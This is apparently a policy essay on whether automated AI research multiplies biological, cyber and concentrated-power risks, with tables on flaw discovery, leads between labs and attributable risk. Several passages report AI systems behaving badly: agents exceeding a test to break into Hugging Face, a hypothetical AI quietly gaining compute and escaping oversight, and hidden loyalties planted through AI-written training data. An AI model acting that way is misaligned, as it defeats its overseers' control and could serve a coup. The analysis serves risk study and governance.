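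| 10% | 9 | 9 |
| 50% | 25 | 45 |
| 90% | 9 | 81 |
| 99% | 1 | 89 |

If attackers and defenders improve together, the danger rises until each finds half of the flaws, then falls. When each finds 90%, attackers still have nine usable flaws, as many as at the start, and one may be enough for an attack. Defenders therefore need to find almost all the flaws before they are much safer. If defenders don't improve, the number of flaws that attackers can use against them rises almost tenfold.

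This makes the effect of acceleration less obvious. If AI systems currently find less than half of the flaws in important software, faster progress would increase the danger at first, but defenders who kept up would get through the dangerous middle period sooner. For organisations that stay in the last column, faster progress would only make the harm happen earlier.

The example also assumes that attackers and defenders find flaws independently. If both use the same model, they will probably find many of the same flaws, which helps defenders who search first. If attackers have the better model, defenders will do worse than the table shows.

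### What acceleration would have to do for defenders

Defenders would benefit most if they had the best models before attackers did. OpenAI tries to give them this head start by releasing Astra's most advanced cyber abilities first to a small group of testers and then to more defenders through the Daybreak Blue programme. The head start won't last long. Diario TI's *GPT-6.2 Astra supera la prueba de ciberataque más difícil del Reino Unido* reports that Haigh expects open models to match during 2027 the ability seen in Zero Energy. If all AI progress doubled in speed, the same head start in ability would last half as long.

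A head start of several months is enough for a large software company to search its own code, but not for an organisation that needs two years to modernise its systems. Equifax spent about two years on such a plan before the attack and still missed several of its main goals. If the length of tasks that models can handle doubled every eight months, it would grow eightfold during a two-year project. At the 4.7-month rate, it would grow about 34-fold.

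Repairs would therefore have to reach slow organisations without much effort on their part. Some already do: when a large provider repairs its software, the firms that rent it benefit. Old and custom-built systems are harder to repair this way. When researchers found the Heartbleed flaw in 2014, many web services fixed it quickly, but buyers of equipment such as industrial control systems had to wait weeks for the manufacturer to test and release an update.

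New software would also have to contain fewer flaws. Murphy and Stone expect AI code review before release to reduce flaws per line. But AI also lets people write far more code, and Murphy and Stone take no position on whether the total number of flaws will rise or fall. Garfinkel and Dafoe's result depends on defenders running out of flaws to find, which may never happen if new code adds flaws as quickly as defenders remove them.

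Where flaws remain, defenders can still catch an attack in progress. Murphy and Stone expect defenders to eventually gain a decisive advantage in doing so, because they control and can watch the whole network, while an attacker has to do something visible to achieve anything. But defenders also have to respond fast enough. OpenAI aims to alert its staff within 30 minutes after its monitoring flags dangerous behaviour by its own models, according to its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). For the most serious alerts, staff then have another 30 minutes to establish that the alert is a false alarm, or they must pause the activity.

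Staff who had an hour to decide how to respond could still interrupt an attack like the fastest one on Zero Energy, which took 5 hours and 18 minutes. An attack ten times as fast would finish in 32 minutes, before their hour was up. Defenders could let an AI system shut down suspicious activity on its own, but then every false alarm would interrupt real work, which a hospital or power company may not want to accept.

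In The Independent's *AI will ‘pain whole swathe of UK economy before providing net benefit’*, the NCSC's technology chief, Ollie Whitehouse, predicts "quite a painful correction" for organisations that can't use AI in their defence, followed by a far better situation overall. Faster AI progress might shorten the painful period for companies that can keep up, but it would give the others less time to prepare.

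### Theft of model weights

Better hacking can also make model weights easier to steal. The weights are a file, so someone who copies them gets the model without paying for research or training, and the developer can't take back the copy. A thief could also retrain the model to stop refusing requests and run it where the developer can't monitor it. If the stolen model can do AI research, the thief can use it as a workforce for their own research.

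The size of that workforce depends on computing power. If OpenAI could run the equivalent of about 20 million AI researchers, as Chan and colleagues estimate, a thief with one hundredth of its computing power could run about 200,000. The thief would also need chips for experiments, and a criminal gang with a few machines could do little research. States and large companies would therefore gain the most from stealing a model to do research. Smaller groups might still want one for hacking.

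When the leading AI models improve quickly, an ordinary stolen model is soon out of date, but one that can do AI research may stay useful for longer because the thief can use it to develop a better model. Theft could therefore let someone automate research years sooner than they otherwise would, and also give them whatever biological and cyber abilities the model has.

Developers are better placed to resist attacks than most companies. They can use their strongest models to defend themselves before anyone else has them, and OpenAI expects models to do most security work soon. OpenAI has also strengthened the protection and encryption of its weights and restricted network access for work with Astra. But spending heavily on security does not guarantee protection. Murphy and Stone note that attackers linked to the Chinese government broke into Microsoft in 2023, and that other state-backed groups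 have accessed commercially sensitive source code.

Automated research may give thieves new opportunities. AI agents run large amounts of code that no person has read, on the same company networks as the rest of the research. OpenAI now isolates such programs so that one compromised program can't by itself reach the internet or other internal networks. A thief may not need the model weights, since the description of a better training method could fit on a few pages. Chan and colleagues suggest that governments consider requiring some automated research systems to run on networks with no outside connection, to protect the weights and sensitive research results.

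These precautions slow research. OpenAI says its stricter security has caused "great cost and delays to frontier research", and estimates that monitoring model activity adds roughly 20% to the computing power that activity needs. Better hacking can therefore slow automated research at careful companies while helping it spread elsewhere. A thief, or a rival that skipped the precautions, would avoid the delays and expense.

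## From automated research to concentrated power

The third risk, concentrated power, arises when very few people control automated research, whereas stolen weights would spread it to more people. Automated research can concentrate power more directly than it can enable a biological or cyber attack, because whoever controls it has a huge workforce that nobody else can hire. An attack also requires a weapon, which faster AI progress may help someone build.

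Some of this concentration of power would happen even without faster progress. If AI systems replaced a company's researchers and worked at the same pace, the company's leaders would depend on far fewer people.

### Employees who can refuse

The leading AI companies need thousands of skilled employees, who can refuse to work on something they think is wrong, resign over it or report it. Suppose a company's leaders have an illegal plan that needs 200 people, each with a 2% chance of exposing it. If they decide independently, there is a 98% chance that at least one will expose the plan. If AI does most of the work and the plan needs only five people, the chance falls to about 10%. Leaders can lower the chance further by picking the five most loyal employees.

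Employees lose some of this influence well before AI does all of the research. *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (Clymer, Duan and colleagues, 2025) counts most of a company's research as automated once giving up its AI agents would reduce productivity more than laying off half of its engineers and researchers. If half of the technical staff walked out in protest at that point, the company would lose less productivity than if it switched off its AI, though the walkout could still hurt it in a close race. Once AI could do all of the research, a walkout would hardly slow the company down.

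*AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo et al., 2025), a report from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, examines what companies might do with AI systems that outsiders never see. Stix and colleagues point out that corporate abuse normally requires human intermediaries and leaves a paper trail, and they expect people who use AI instead to be much harder to catch. This isn't certain, because a company can record everything its AI agents do, which might give investigators more evidence than usual. But the people responsible for the abuse might also control those records.

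AI systems could refuse too. Developers already train public models to reject many harmful requests, and a model that rejected illegal orders from its own developer would replace part of the lost check. But the versions a company uses internally may have fewer safeguards than the public ones, and the people who train a model can train it to stop refusing.

### AI systems loyal to a few people

A small group would gain most from AI systems that put its wishes above the law. Stix and colleagues draw on *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), in which Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar analyse how a few people could use AI to seize power. One way is to change the model specification, the document that sets out how a model should behave, so that it requires the model to obey the company's chief executive without exception. The model would then follow illegal orders as readily as legal ones. Anyone who read the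 specification could object to this requirement, but a hidden loyalty is harder to detect because the model behaves normally until the people it secretly serves need its help.

Automated research could pass a hidden loyalty from one model to the next. Chan and colleagues warn that AI systems with goals of their own could "poison" the development of their successors. Clymer and colleagues describe how AI agents could do this by generating large amounts of training data with dangerous goals embedded in it. A person who corrupted such an agent could use the same method. If AI wrote the training data for the next ten models and nobody checked most of it, a single act of tampering might affect all ten, including any sold to a government.

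The loyalty of AI systems is difficult to guarantee. In July, OpenAI agents that were supposed to be completing a test went far beyond it and broke into Hugging Face. Someone planning a coup would have to trust similar systems with weapons or sensitive computers.

Stix and colleagues imagine an AI system whose task is to improve AI research. It discovers that it gets more done with more computing power and less human oversight, so it gains both while appearing to work as intended. By the time people notice, they may find it very hard to take back control. A coup that relied on such a system could leave the AI in charge instead of the plotters, a risk that might deter careful plotters but not careless ones.

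### Secret use inside companies

A small group could prepare most freely if nobody outside knew what its AI systems could do. Stix and colleagues expect companies to use a growing number of their most advanced systems only internally, possibly without ever releasing them. Automated research gives companies a reason to do this, because a developer may gain more from using a model that can replace scarce researchers than from selling it, especially if selling it would help rivals catch up.

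Outsiders might also miss a software-driven intelligence explosion. A company that improves its algorithms on chips it already owns gives none of the signs that reveal a new data centre, such as construction, chip orders or electricity use. Earlier advances also reached the public as products, which let people test them and prepare for the next ones.

The law doesn't fill this gap very well. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) finds that AI rules require little disclosure about internal development and use, and that most duties begin when a company releases a system. Stix and colleagues are somewhat more hopeful about the law's wording. They reviewed more than 20 enacted and proposed US and EU legal texts and found that "deploy" could often cover use inside a company. The EU's AI Act, for example, applies to systems that a provider supplies "for own use".

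But a law can cover internal use without requiring companies to report what a government needs to know. According to Chan and colleagues, current reporting rules either don't adequately cover the internal use of AI for research or don't specify what companies must report. Some companies publish figures voluntarily, such as Anthropic's estimate of how much of its research is completed by AI, but a company with something to hide could stop publishing them.

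Stix and colleagues illustrate the danger with a scenario in which an executive and a few trusted researchers get unrestricted access to their company's next model. The company may have limited access for an ordinary reason, such as preventing leaks to competitors. The group starts with legitimate work and gradually begins using the model for its own purposes. The members might ask the model for help with a difficult regulator, then for a profile of the regulator's weaknesses, then for a campaign to replace the regulator, and no single step need look like the start of a coup.

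The scenario is hypothetical, and outsiders know very little about how companies use AI internally. A company that keeps its best model to itself also gives up sales that would pay for the chips it needs to stay ahead, and its investors will want to know why its products have fallen behind. Long periods of complete secrecy therefore seem less likely than short ones, but a group with a fast-moving AI system might need only a short one.

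### How far a lead could grow

How much a group can do in that time depends partly on how far its AI is ahead of everyone else's. Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that open models were about four months behind closed ones, which gives a rough idea of how long others take to catch up.

If the leader's progress became ten times as fast and followers still reached each level of ability four months later, the leader would stay ahead by as much progress as now takes 40 months. GPT-4 and GPT-5.5 were released 37 months apart, in March 2023 and April 2026, so a follower would be in about the same position as a company with GPT-4 competing against one with GPT-5.5.

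This calculation assumes that the leader reaches the tenfold pace immediately and keeps it up for at least four months. Whether it can do so depends on the returns to research effort and on whether computing power runs short. The calculation also assumes that the lag stays at four months, which means that followers speed up tenfold four months after the leader does. If they don't, they keep falling further behind. The table compares some possibilities, all starting with a four-month lead and a leader whose progress has just become ten times as fast.

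| What the followers do | Lead after 4 months | Lead after 12 months |
|---|---|---|
| Keep today's pace | 40 months | 112 months |
| Speed up tenfold, four months later than the leader | 40 months | 40 months |
| Speed up fivefold at once | 24 months | 64 months |
| Speed up tenfold at once | 4 months | 4 months |

*The table gives each lead in months of progress at today's pace.*

In the last row, the leader's advantage in ability doesn't grow, and the followers can make up the difference in about 12 days. A smaller acceleration also matters much less. In an example from Stix and colleagues, AI raises the improvement in algorithms from threefold to ninefold a year, so a year's progress takes six months. A four-month lag would then equal eight months of progress at today's pace.

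Followers could speed up by automating their own research, buying access to the leader's model, or copying it. They could copy it by stealing it or by distillation, which means training their own model on its outputs. But if the leader keeps its best models inside the company, followers can't buy access to them or distill them, so secrecy could lengthen a short lead.

The leader also has closer competitors than open models. On the Epoch Capabilities Index, the best models that OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Meta had released by May 2026 scored between 155 and 160. Their uncertainty ranges overlap, so the index can't reliably show which company was ahead. If the nearest rival is one month behind, a tenfold pace turns that lead into ten months, not 40.

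These companies also divide the computing power. If four companies each had a quarter of the chips, the three behind could together run three times as many experiments as the leader, though they would duplicate some of one another's work. A single company could extend its lead more easily if its rivals merged with it or ran out of money.

The four-month figure is uncertain. The average gap was 8 points on the index, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released more than eight months apart, so the apparent lag can depend on whether it is estimated from dates or scores. An earlier Epoch AI estimate put the lag at three months, while Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports a lag of about seven months on a furniture assembly test.

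A forum article, *How far behind are open models*, argues that public benchmarks make the gap between open and closed models look almost half as large as it is. Some of the difference may arise because researchers run open models through outside companies, which may run them badly. Open models have also become more useful in practice. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, judge that GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the coding and agent tasks that made Anthropic's models so profitable. If the true lag is three to eight months, then at ten times today's pace it would equal 30 to 80 months of progress at the current rate.

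A lead measured in months of progress can also overstate how long the leader has to act. With a constant four-month lag, the leader is always 40 months of progress ahead, but it has only four months to use any given system before others have something similar. That may be enough time for a cyberattack or a persuasion campaign, but it is probably too short to build a new arms industry, unless the leader can use each new system to protect its lead.

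### Military advantage and pre-emption

A lead could be more dangerous if a state held it, because states already have armed forces and intelligence agencies that can use it. Chan and colleagues cite cyberspace as one area where a modest lead could become decisive.

So far, cyberattacks have rarely been decisive in war. CNAS (2025), an American defence think tank, gives the example of Russia's 2022 invasion of Ukraine, where cyberattacks played a fairly modest role even though many experts had expected a sweeping cyber campaign. A sophisticated attack takes months of planning and thousands of hours of labour, so it is hard to have one ready when soldiers need it.

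AI could remove much of that delay. Suppose an attack requires 4,000 hours of expert work. Ten specialists would need about ten weeks. A thousand AI agents working at the same speed could finish in four hours if they divided the work perfectly. They probably couldn't, but even if coordination made it take fifty times as long, they would finish in just over a week. A state with enough computing power could also prepare attacks on hundreds of targets at once.

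In the RAND paper *Artificial Intelligence and the Risk of Strategic Cyberattack*, Sulmeyer (2026) also expects AI to make cyberattacks more useful strategically, mainly by easing the shortage of experts. He names two other obstacles, the difficulty of predicting what an attack will do and complex secrecy rules. He expects AI to affect each of these obstacles, though not equally.

More labour would do little to help a general who doesn't know whether a cyberattack will shut down an enemy's air defences for a week or an hour. AI could simulate the enemy's network, but only as accurately as spies and sensors have mapped it. The secrecy rules are set by policy, so better AI doesn't change them by itself. A rival with nuclear weapons could threaten to retaliate even after losing badly in cyberspace. To remove that threat, an attacker would have to disable almost all the weapons at once and be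 confident that it had succeeded.

A state may not know how large its lead is. CSIS, another American think tank, says in *Making AI Work for Cyber Defenders* that by most assessments China will match the latest American cyber models in slightly less than a year, if it hasn't already. If China has already caught up, the United States has no lead in cyber models to multiply. If China stays ten months behind while progress becomes ten times faster, the gap would equal more than eight years of progress at today's pace.

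This uncertainty can be dangerous even if no intelligence explosion happens. Suppose a government believes there is a 20% chance that a rival's automated research will soon leave it defenceless. Sabotage then seems worthwhile if its expected harm to the government is less than a fifth of the harm of being left defenceless. The government may act on this belief even if the rival's project later turns out to have stalled. Secret internal use makes the problem worse because the rival can't easily show that it is doing nothing alarming.

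Chan and colleagues cite *Superintelligence Strategy* for the warning that rivals might take or threaten pre-emptive action. That paper, by Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, describes a form of deterrence in which states sabotage any rival that bids for AI dominance. This might discourage such bids, but it could also start a great-power war if a government misjudged what its rival was doing or how it would respond. Ord uses great-power war as his main example of a risk factor.

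The calculation also leaves out the option of waiting. A government that expects to copy its rival's methods within a few months has much less reason to risk a war than one that expects to fall permanently behind. The objections to the lead example therefore apply here too, because the case for striking first weakens as catching up gets easier. Better defences could also help, because a state that can protect its essential systems has less to fear from being second.

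### From capability to power

Having much better AI than everyone else isn't enough to take control of a country. The head of an AI company who wanted to take over a government would find few automated systems to seize unless the government and the army had already adopted AI. The plotter would also need physical means, such as weapons and electricity, and legal authority, since banks, police and courts follow orders from officials, not company executives. After a successful takeover, the new government would still need millions of people to go to work, pay taxes and obey it.

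All of this gives opponents time and opportunities to respond. AI runs in data centres, which police can enter and power companies can disconnect. A company trying to build a secret army of drones would need factories, materials and suppliers. If the factories took two years to build and the company's lead lasted four months, rivals would have similar AI long before the first drone was ready.

Someone with superior AI could try to skip some of these steps. Stix and colleagues, again drawing on Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, describe how plotters could hack into automated military systems instead of building their own, and paralyse the defenders' response before resistance forms. This would work only if the armed forces had already automated enough of their weapons, and Stix and colleagues think the danger is particularly acute where AI is deeply integrated into the military and security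 services. Chan and colleagues also mention targeted persuasion of key decision-makers, which might win over people with legal authority, though their subordinates might still refuse to obey.

The strongest reply to the case for slow change is that automation could remove this last obstacle, because the leaders of an automated state would need fewer people to cooperate. Suppose a president orders the arrest of the opposition's leaders, and the operation needs 10,000 police officers and officials. If a third of them refuse, it probably fails. If software handles the surveillance, paperwork and dispatch, and drones patrol the streets, the president might need only 300 willing people, or 3% of the original 10,000.

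People who already hold office may be more dangerous than company executives. A head of government may have an army and the authority to command it, which an executive lacks, but depends mainly on other people's willingness to carry out orders. Automated systems could carry out orders that people would refuse, particularly if the systems were built to obey the head of government even when that meant breaking the law.

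Power could also shift without a coup. Stix and colleagues describe governments that come to depend on a company's AI for critical operations or advice, which gives the company influence even if it doesn't seek it. Officials would adopt the systems voluntarily, and the company would break no law. A government could switch providers if several companies offered similar systems. But if one company were 40 months ahead, switching would mean accepting much worse intelligence analysis or cyber defence, and the government might give in to the company's demands instead.

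Governments have ordinary reasons to automate, such as saving money and keeping up with other countries, and rapid AI progress would add to the pressure to automate. But they can still choose which functions to automate and which orders need a person's approval. Chan and colleagues suggest buying AI tools that strengthen the checks between branches of government, and requiring AI systems to follow the law.

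The risk of concentrated power depends heavily on whether AI research accelerates before or after governments automate their work. If it accelerates while people still run most of the state, a would-be autocrat with superb AI must still persuade or coerce thousands of them. If governments automate first, far fewer people would be in a position to refuse.

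## How much of each risk would exist without automated research

A government could automate much of its work with AI systems it can already buy, so some of the danger of concentrated power would remain even if AI research never sped up. Existing models also give some help with known biological weapons and can break into weakly defended networks. These existing risks count against the third premise of the multiplier argument, that much of each risk would disappear if automated research did not accelerate progress.

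### The order in which companies reached their thresholds

OpenAI first treated a model as High in biology in July 2025 and in cybersecurity in February 2026. Its framework uses the High level for abilities that significantly increase existing routes to severe harm. On 1 September 2026, OpenAI named Astra as its first model at the Critical level in cybersecurity.

No company appears to have declared by early October that it had reached a threshold for AI research. On 22 September, Anthropic reported in its system card for Claude Opus 5.5 that its internal measures did not show AI causing a sustained doubling in the pace of development. Anthropic made its declaration to investors on 10 November. In the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, dated 9 November, Anthropic wrote that the model does not meet the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". Zinner points out that both statements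 can be true because one concerns a single model and the other concerns the company's overall pace. OpenAI does not appear to have made a similar declaration.

Serious biological and cyber abilities therefore arrived before AI could do all of AI research, so they don't require an intelligence explosion. But AI was already doing part of the research, and its share grew quickly during 2026. *OpenAI lays out its progress towards 'recursive self-improvement'* (Kahn, 2026) reports OpenAI's claim that its agents now do three days of work for every day its human researchers do. Automated research probably contributed little to the first High ratings and much more to Astra.

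The announcement dates are also a rough guide to when the abilities arrived. OpenAI tightened its controls on Astra in August, when it could not yet tell whether the model was at the Critical level. A company that waits for clear evidence of faster research will announce it late, and Anthropic acknowledges in its filing that it has previously failed to identify a significant acceleration until after it occurred. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) finds it plausible that Anthropic had crossed its threshold by 15 July, seven weeks before OpenAI rated Astra Critical. Zinner adds that most of the relevant researchers at both organisations lean towards thinking it had not.

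The thresholds also differ in how large a change they require. OpenAI's High level for AI research requires only a gain over 2024 equivalent to giving each of its researchers a very good mid-career engineer as an assistant. Anthropic's threshold requires the whole company to make two years of progress in one. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) also records changes to the company's thresholds for both AI research and new biological weapons. The announcements could have come in a different order if the thresholds had been defined differently.

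### How much sooner the dangerous abilities arrived

A better test is to ask when the same abilities would have arrived if people had done all the research. After examining Anthropic's internal data for about 11 weeks, METR estimated that the benchmark scores of Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR was confident that faster growth in the computing power used for training did not cause the change.

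METR's best guess is that AI accounts for about 80% of the speed-up, according to 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement). A hiring spree, a new source of data or a research breakthrough might have started the speed-up, but METR thinks none of them can explain why it has lasted.

If AI supplied 80% of the extra pace, Anthropic's models would still have improved about 1.2 times as fast as before without it. If the same numbers hold for OpenAI, which nobody has shown, then in the 11 months between October 2025 and Astra's Critical rating, OpenAI made progress that would have taken almost 21 months at the old pace. Without AI's contribution, that progress would have taken nearly 18 months, so a model like Astra would have arrived about seven months later, in the spring of 2027. METR's overall range for the speed-up is 1.3 to 3 times, which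 gives a delay of between two and a half months and just over a year.

Seven months may be too long. Anthropic was fairly confident in August that factors other than AI had caused the speed-up in 2025, and credited AI with helping to sustain it. AI's share was therefore probably below 80% for part of the period. The first High rating in biology came before October 2025, so this acceleration can't have contributed to it.

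People outside the AI companies have also seen less of the acceleration. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz accepts that the public models alone could suggest one jump, at Claude Mythos, and an otherwise steady pace. He thinks the scores of Anthropic's unreleased models rule out that reading. But an attacker limited to public models can't benefit from an unreleased one unless someone steals it.

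Automated research seems to have brought dangerous abilities forward by months so far, but its future effect could be much larger. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, argues that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. Cotra works at METR but took no part in its assessment.

### What else raises the three risks

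AI would keep improving quickly even if people did all the research. Human researchers developed the first reasoning models, probably with little help from AI. Computing power is also growing almost elevenfold every two years, at the rate Lermen gives. Customers pay for much of this growth. Todd calculates in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the combined revenue of the leading companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of 8-fold in the part of 2026 he covers. This revenue partly depends on automated research, because faster research gives the companies better products to sell.

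Some of the danger would grow even if the leading companies stopped improving their models today, because developers of open models would continue to catch up. People who now have to get past a company's safeguards could then download a model with similar abilities and remove its restrictions. Small firms with weak security would therefore need better defences whether or not AI research accelerated.

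Several causes of biological risk, such as open biological models, automated laboratories and accidents in government weapons programmes, do not depend on advanced general models. Automated research could still make some of them more dangerous, for example by improving the AI agents that operate biological models.

Power can concentrate through money, chips and politics even without automated research. If two companies have equally good models but one has ten times as many chips, that company can run ten times as many AI workers, and it keeps this advantage if AI progress stops. Very few companies can pay for the largest data centres, and a government that controls the supply of chips can decide who gets them. A president can also fill the courts and the police with loyalists, as many have done without AI, and then use existing software to watch the opposition.

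The attributable share leaves out one way automated research concentrates power. Employees lose influence when AI replaces them, even if research gets no faster. A rule that kept progress at its present pace would not restore that influence. Employees would keep it only if the company still depended on them.

### The case that institutions matter more than invention

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor give a more general reason to doubt that the speed of AI research matters so much. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they compare AI with earlier general-purpose technologies such as electricity. They distinguish between inventing new methods, developing useful products, and getting people and organisations to adopt those products, which is slow. Factory owners gained little from electric motors until they had rearranged their buildings and work, which took decades.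 Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to spread slowly too, especially where mistakes are dangerous, so a much better model might change little outside the laboratory for years.

They apply similar reasoning to misuse. A model asked for a persuasive email can't easily distinguish a marketer from someone who wants to steal passwords, but an email provider can check who sent the message and where its links lead. Better email filters would therefore protect people against several generations of models, however quickly those models arrived.

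However, slow adoption protects people only against harmful uses that depend on widespread adoption. A hospital has to test a new security system, train its staff and find the money, while a criminal gang can use a new model on the day it appears. If defenders adopt AI more slowly than attackers, faster invention widens the gap between them. AI companies also adopt their own models very quickly, so the delays that hold back hospitals and factories do little to slow automated research.

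This reply is most convincing for cyberattacks. It is weaker for biological weapons, because an attacker with an excellent model still needs materials, equipment and practice. For concentrated power, much of Narayanan and Kapoor's case holds, since a would-be autocrat has to wait until ministries, police and armies have adopted AI. But these institutions might adopt it faster than factories adopted electric motors, particularly if they fear a foreign rival.

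Amodei (2026) also argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the risks depend heavily on the choices of the people who build AI and the societies that govern it. He says that whether someone can misuse a model for a cyberattack or a biological weapon depends on the developer's safeguards and how well it tests them. But he concludes that AI development has to slow down enough for people to make these choices safely. Strong institutions and a slower pace can therefore be complements. For example, a country that needs five years to build good defences needs both institutions that will build them and AI progress slow enough for the defences to be ready in time.

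### Calculating the attributable share

A simple formula shows what the third premise requires. Let *R* be a risk without an intelligence explosion, *q* the probability that automated research causes one, and *m* the number by which an explosion would multiply the risk. The overall risk is the average of the two cases, weighted by their probabilities:

overall risk = *(1 − q)R + qmR = R[1 + q(m − 1)]*

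If automated research could not cause an explosion, the risk would be *R*. The difference is *q(m − 1)R*, and dividing it by the overall risk gives the part that would disappear:

attributable share = *q(m − 1) / [1 + q(m − 1)]*

Epidemiologists use the same formula to estimate how much of a disease would disappear if nobody smoked. In that case, *q* is the proportion of people who smoke and *m* is how much more often smokers get the disease.

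With a 30% chance of an explosion that triples the risk, the attributable share is 0.6/1.6, or 37.5%. If the explosion raises the risk by only a fifth, the share falls to 0.06/1.06, which is under 6%. All the inputs in the table are illustrative.

| Effect of an explosion on the risk | Share if *q* = 10% | Share if *q* = 30% | Share if *q* = 60% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falls by a fifth (*m* = 0.8) | −2% | −6% | −14% |
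| Rises by a fifth (*m* = 1.2) | 2% | 6% | 11% |
| Triples (*m* = 3) | 17% | 37.5% | 55% |
| Rises tenfold (*m* = 10) | 47% | 73% | 84% |

A negative share means that preventing the explosion would increase the risk. This could happen if AI sped up defence more than attack.

Someone who is certain that an explosion will happen, but thinks it would raise a risk by only a fifth, should attribute just 17% of that risk to it. Evidence about the speed of AI research therefore can't establish the third premise by itself. *m* will also differ between risks and within a single risk. For example, it is probably higher for new biological weapons than for known ones.

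The formula assumes that an explosion either happens or doesn't, but a smaller acceleration can also do harm. Suppose there is a 30% chance of an explosion that triples the risk, and a further 50% chance of a lasting but modest speed-up that raises it by a fifth. The terms *q(m − 1)* for the two cases add up to 0.7, and the share rises from 37.5% to 41%. Since no probability can exceed 100%, the multiplier *m* is also limited to at most 2.5 for a risk that is already 40%.

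### Why nobody has measured the multiplier

No intelligence explosion has happened, so there is no case to compare with ordinary progress. The harms are also very rare. If the annual chance of a human-caused epidemic rose tenfold, from 0.3% to 3%, several decades could still pass without one.

METR's work at Anthropic measures how fast models improve, which is only one factor in *m*. According to NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, the estimate of a doubled pace covers "well specified tasks". Models may improve more slowly at helping with laboratory work and at political persuasion. Outsiders also can't check much of the reasoning. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers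 speed up.

Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, wrote that the acceleration of AI progress "determines how quickly the risks from advanced models increase". This is plausible if defences improve at a fixed pace. But if AI also speeds up defences, the risks could grow more slowly than the models' abilities, or even shrink.

Researchers can instead ask people to forecast the effects, as the pilot study *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* does. But forecasters have no earlier explosion to check their judgement against, and they could easily confuse correlation with causation. An explosion is most likely in a future where AI is already very capable, and that future would be more dangerous anyway. To estimate *m*, forecasters have to imagine the same future with and without the acceleration.

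Existing surveys of biological risk do not compare the risk with and without automated research. In one survey, the median expert expected certain AI abilities to raise the risk from 0.3% to 1.5% a year. To find *m*, one also needs to know when those abilities would have arrived without automated research.

Suppose they would arrive at the start of 2030 without automated research and at the start of 2028 with it. The multiplier *m* from this two-year shift depends on the period measured. From 2027 to 2029, the yearly risks add up to 0.9% without automated research and 3.3% with it, so *m* is about 3.7. From 2027 to 2036, they add up to 11.4% and 13.8%, so *m* is only about 1.2.

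The result changes again if a defence that brings the annual risk back to 0.3% is ready at the start of 2030 in both cases. The ten-year totals become 3% without automated research and 5.4% with it, which makes *m* 1.8. Acceleration then exposes people to two dangerous years that they would otherwise have avoided.

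## Whether acting on automated research reduces all three risks

The fourth premise of the multiplier argument is that there is a good way to remove the risk that automated research adds, and that the same measures would reduce biological, cyber and power risks together. This could be false even if automated research adds a great deal to a risk. The measures are *upstream* because they act on the research itself, before its effects spread into separate dangers. DNA screening and software patching are *downstream* because each acts on only one danger.

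The table compares four upstream measures that researchers and companies have proposed.

| Measure | Biological risk | Cyber risk | Concentrated power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reporting on research automation | Helps only if governments start building defences sooner | Helps only if defenders use the warning | Makes a secret lead harder to hide, but may inform a government that would misuse it |
| Outside auditors inside companies | Can check that tests and safeguards work | Can check that monitoring catches runaway agents | Adds witnesses, if they may look at what executives do and can publish what they find |
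| Limits on the pace of improvement | Give slow defences time, but delay AI-designed medicines | Give slow organisations time, but delay better repair tools | Narrow a lead if they bind everyone, and widen it if they don't |
| Security of model weights | Keeps the best models behind safeguards, but does nothing about open models | Also denies thieves a hacking tool | Keeps AI researchers from thieves, but gives the owner a reason for secrecy |

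### Reporting and outside auditors

Chan and colleagues suggest that governments consider requiring companies to report three kinds of information:

- what holds research back, including how a company divides its spending between people, experiments and AI workers
- how much of the research AI does, and how fast algorithms are improving
- how the company decides to use its research systems more widely, how it supervises them, and what has gone wrong

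Reports reduce biological risk only if someone acts on them. In the exposure-window model at four times today's pace, a report that led a government to start work on the slow-to-build defence today, rather than when the danger arrives, would shorten the exposure by a year and a half.

Reporting reduces the danger of concentrated power more directly, because a small group that must disclose what its systems can do will find it harder to prepare in secret. But if only the government reads the reports, they won't restrain a president who wants to misuse the systems, and they may show which company to pressure. Chan and colleagues would also send the reports to independent auditors.

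News of a sudden acceleration could also frighten a foreign rival into sabotage. Chan and colleagues recommend that countries share information about incidents and agree on which early warnings to report. This might prevent some false alarms.

A company could still report misleading figures. Chan and colleagues therefore suggest placing auditors or supervisors inside some AI companies, and point to American regulators of nuclear plants and banks as examples to follow. OpenAI has started a limited version of this, signing agreements on 16 November 2026 with the evaluators Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, the evaluators can see source code, training data and some unreleased models, depending on what each assessment needs, and can talk to the researchers responsible.

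The four assignments concern whether AI systems behave as intended and whether OpenAI's monitoring would detect it if they didn't. Both questions are relevant to incidents like the break-in at Hugging Face. As OpenAI describes them, none of the assignments covers whether a few executives are using the systems for their own purposes, which would matter most for the risk of concentrated power.

The rules on publication would also make such misuse hard to expose. Under Apollo's terms, which Mowshowitz quotes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what employees say unless OpenAI confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so. If an employee told Apollo about an illegal plan, Apollo might therefore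 be able to publish only that OpenAI had declined to confirm a statement.

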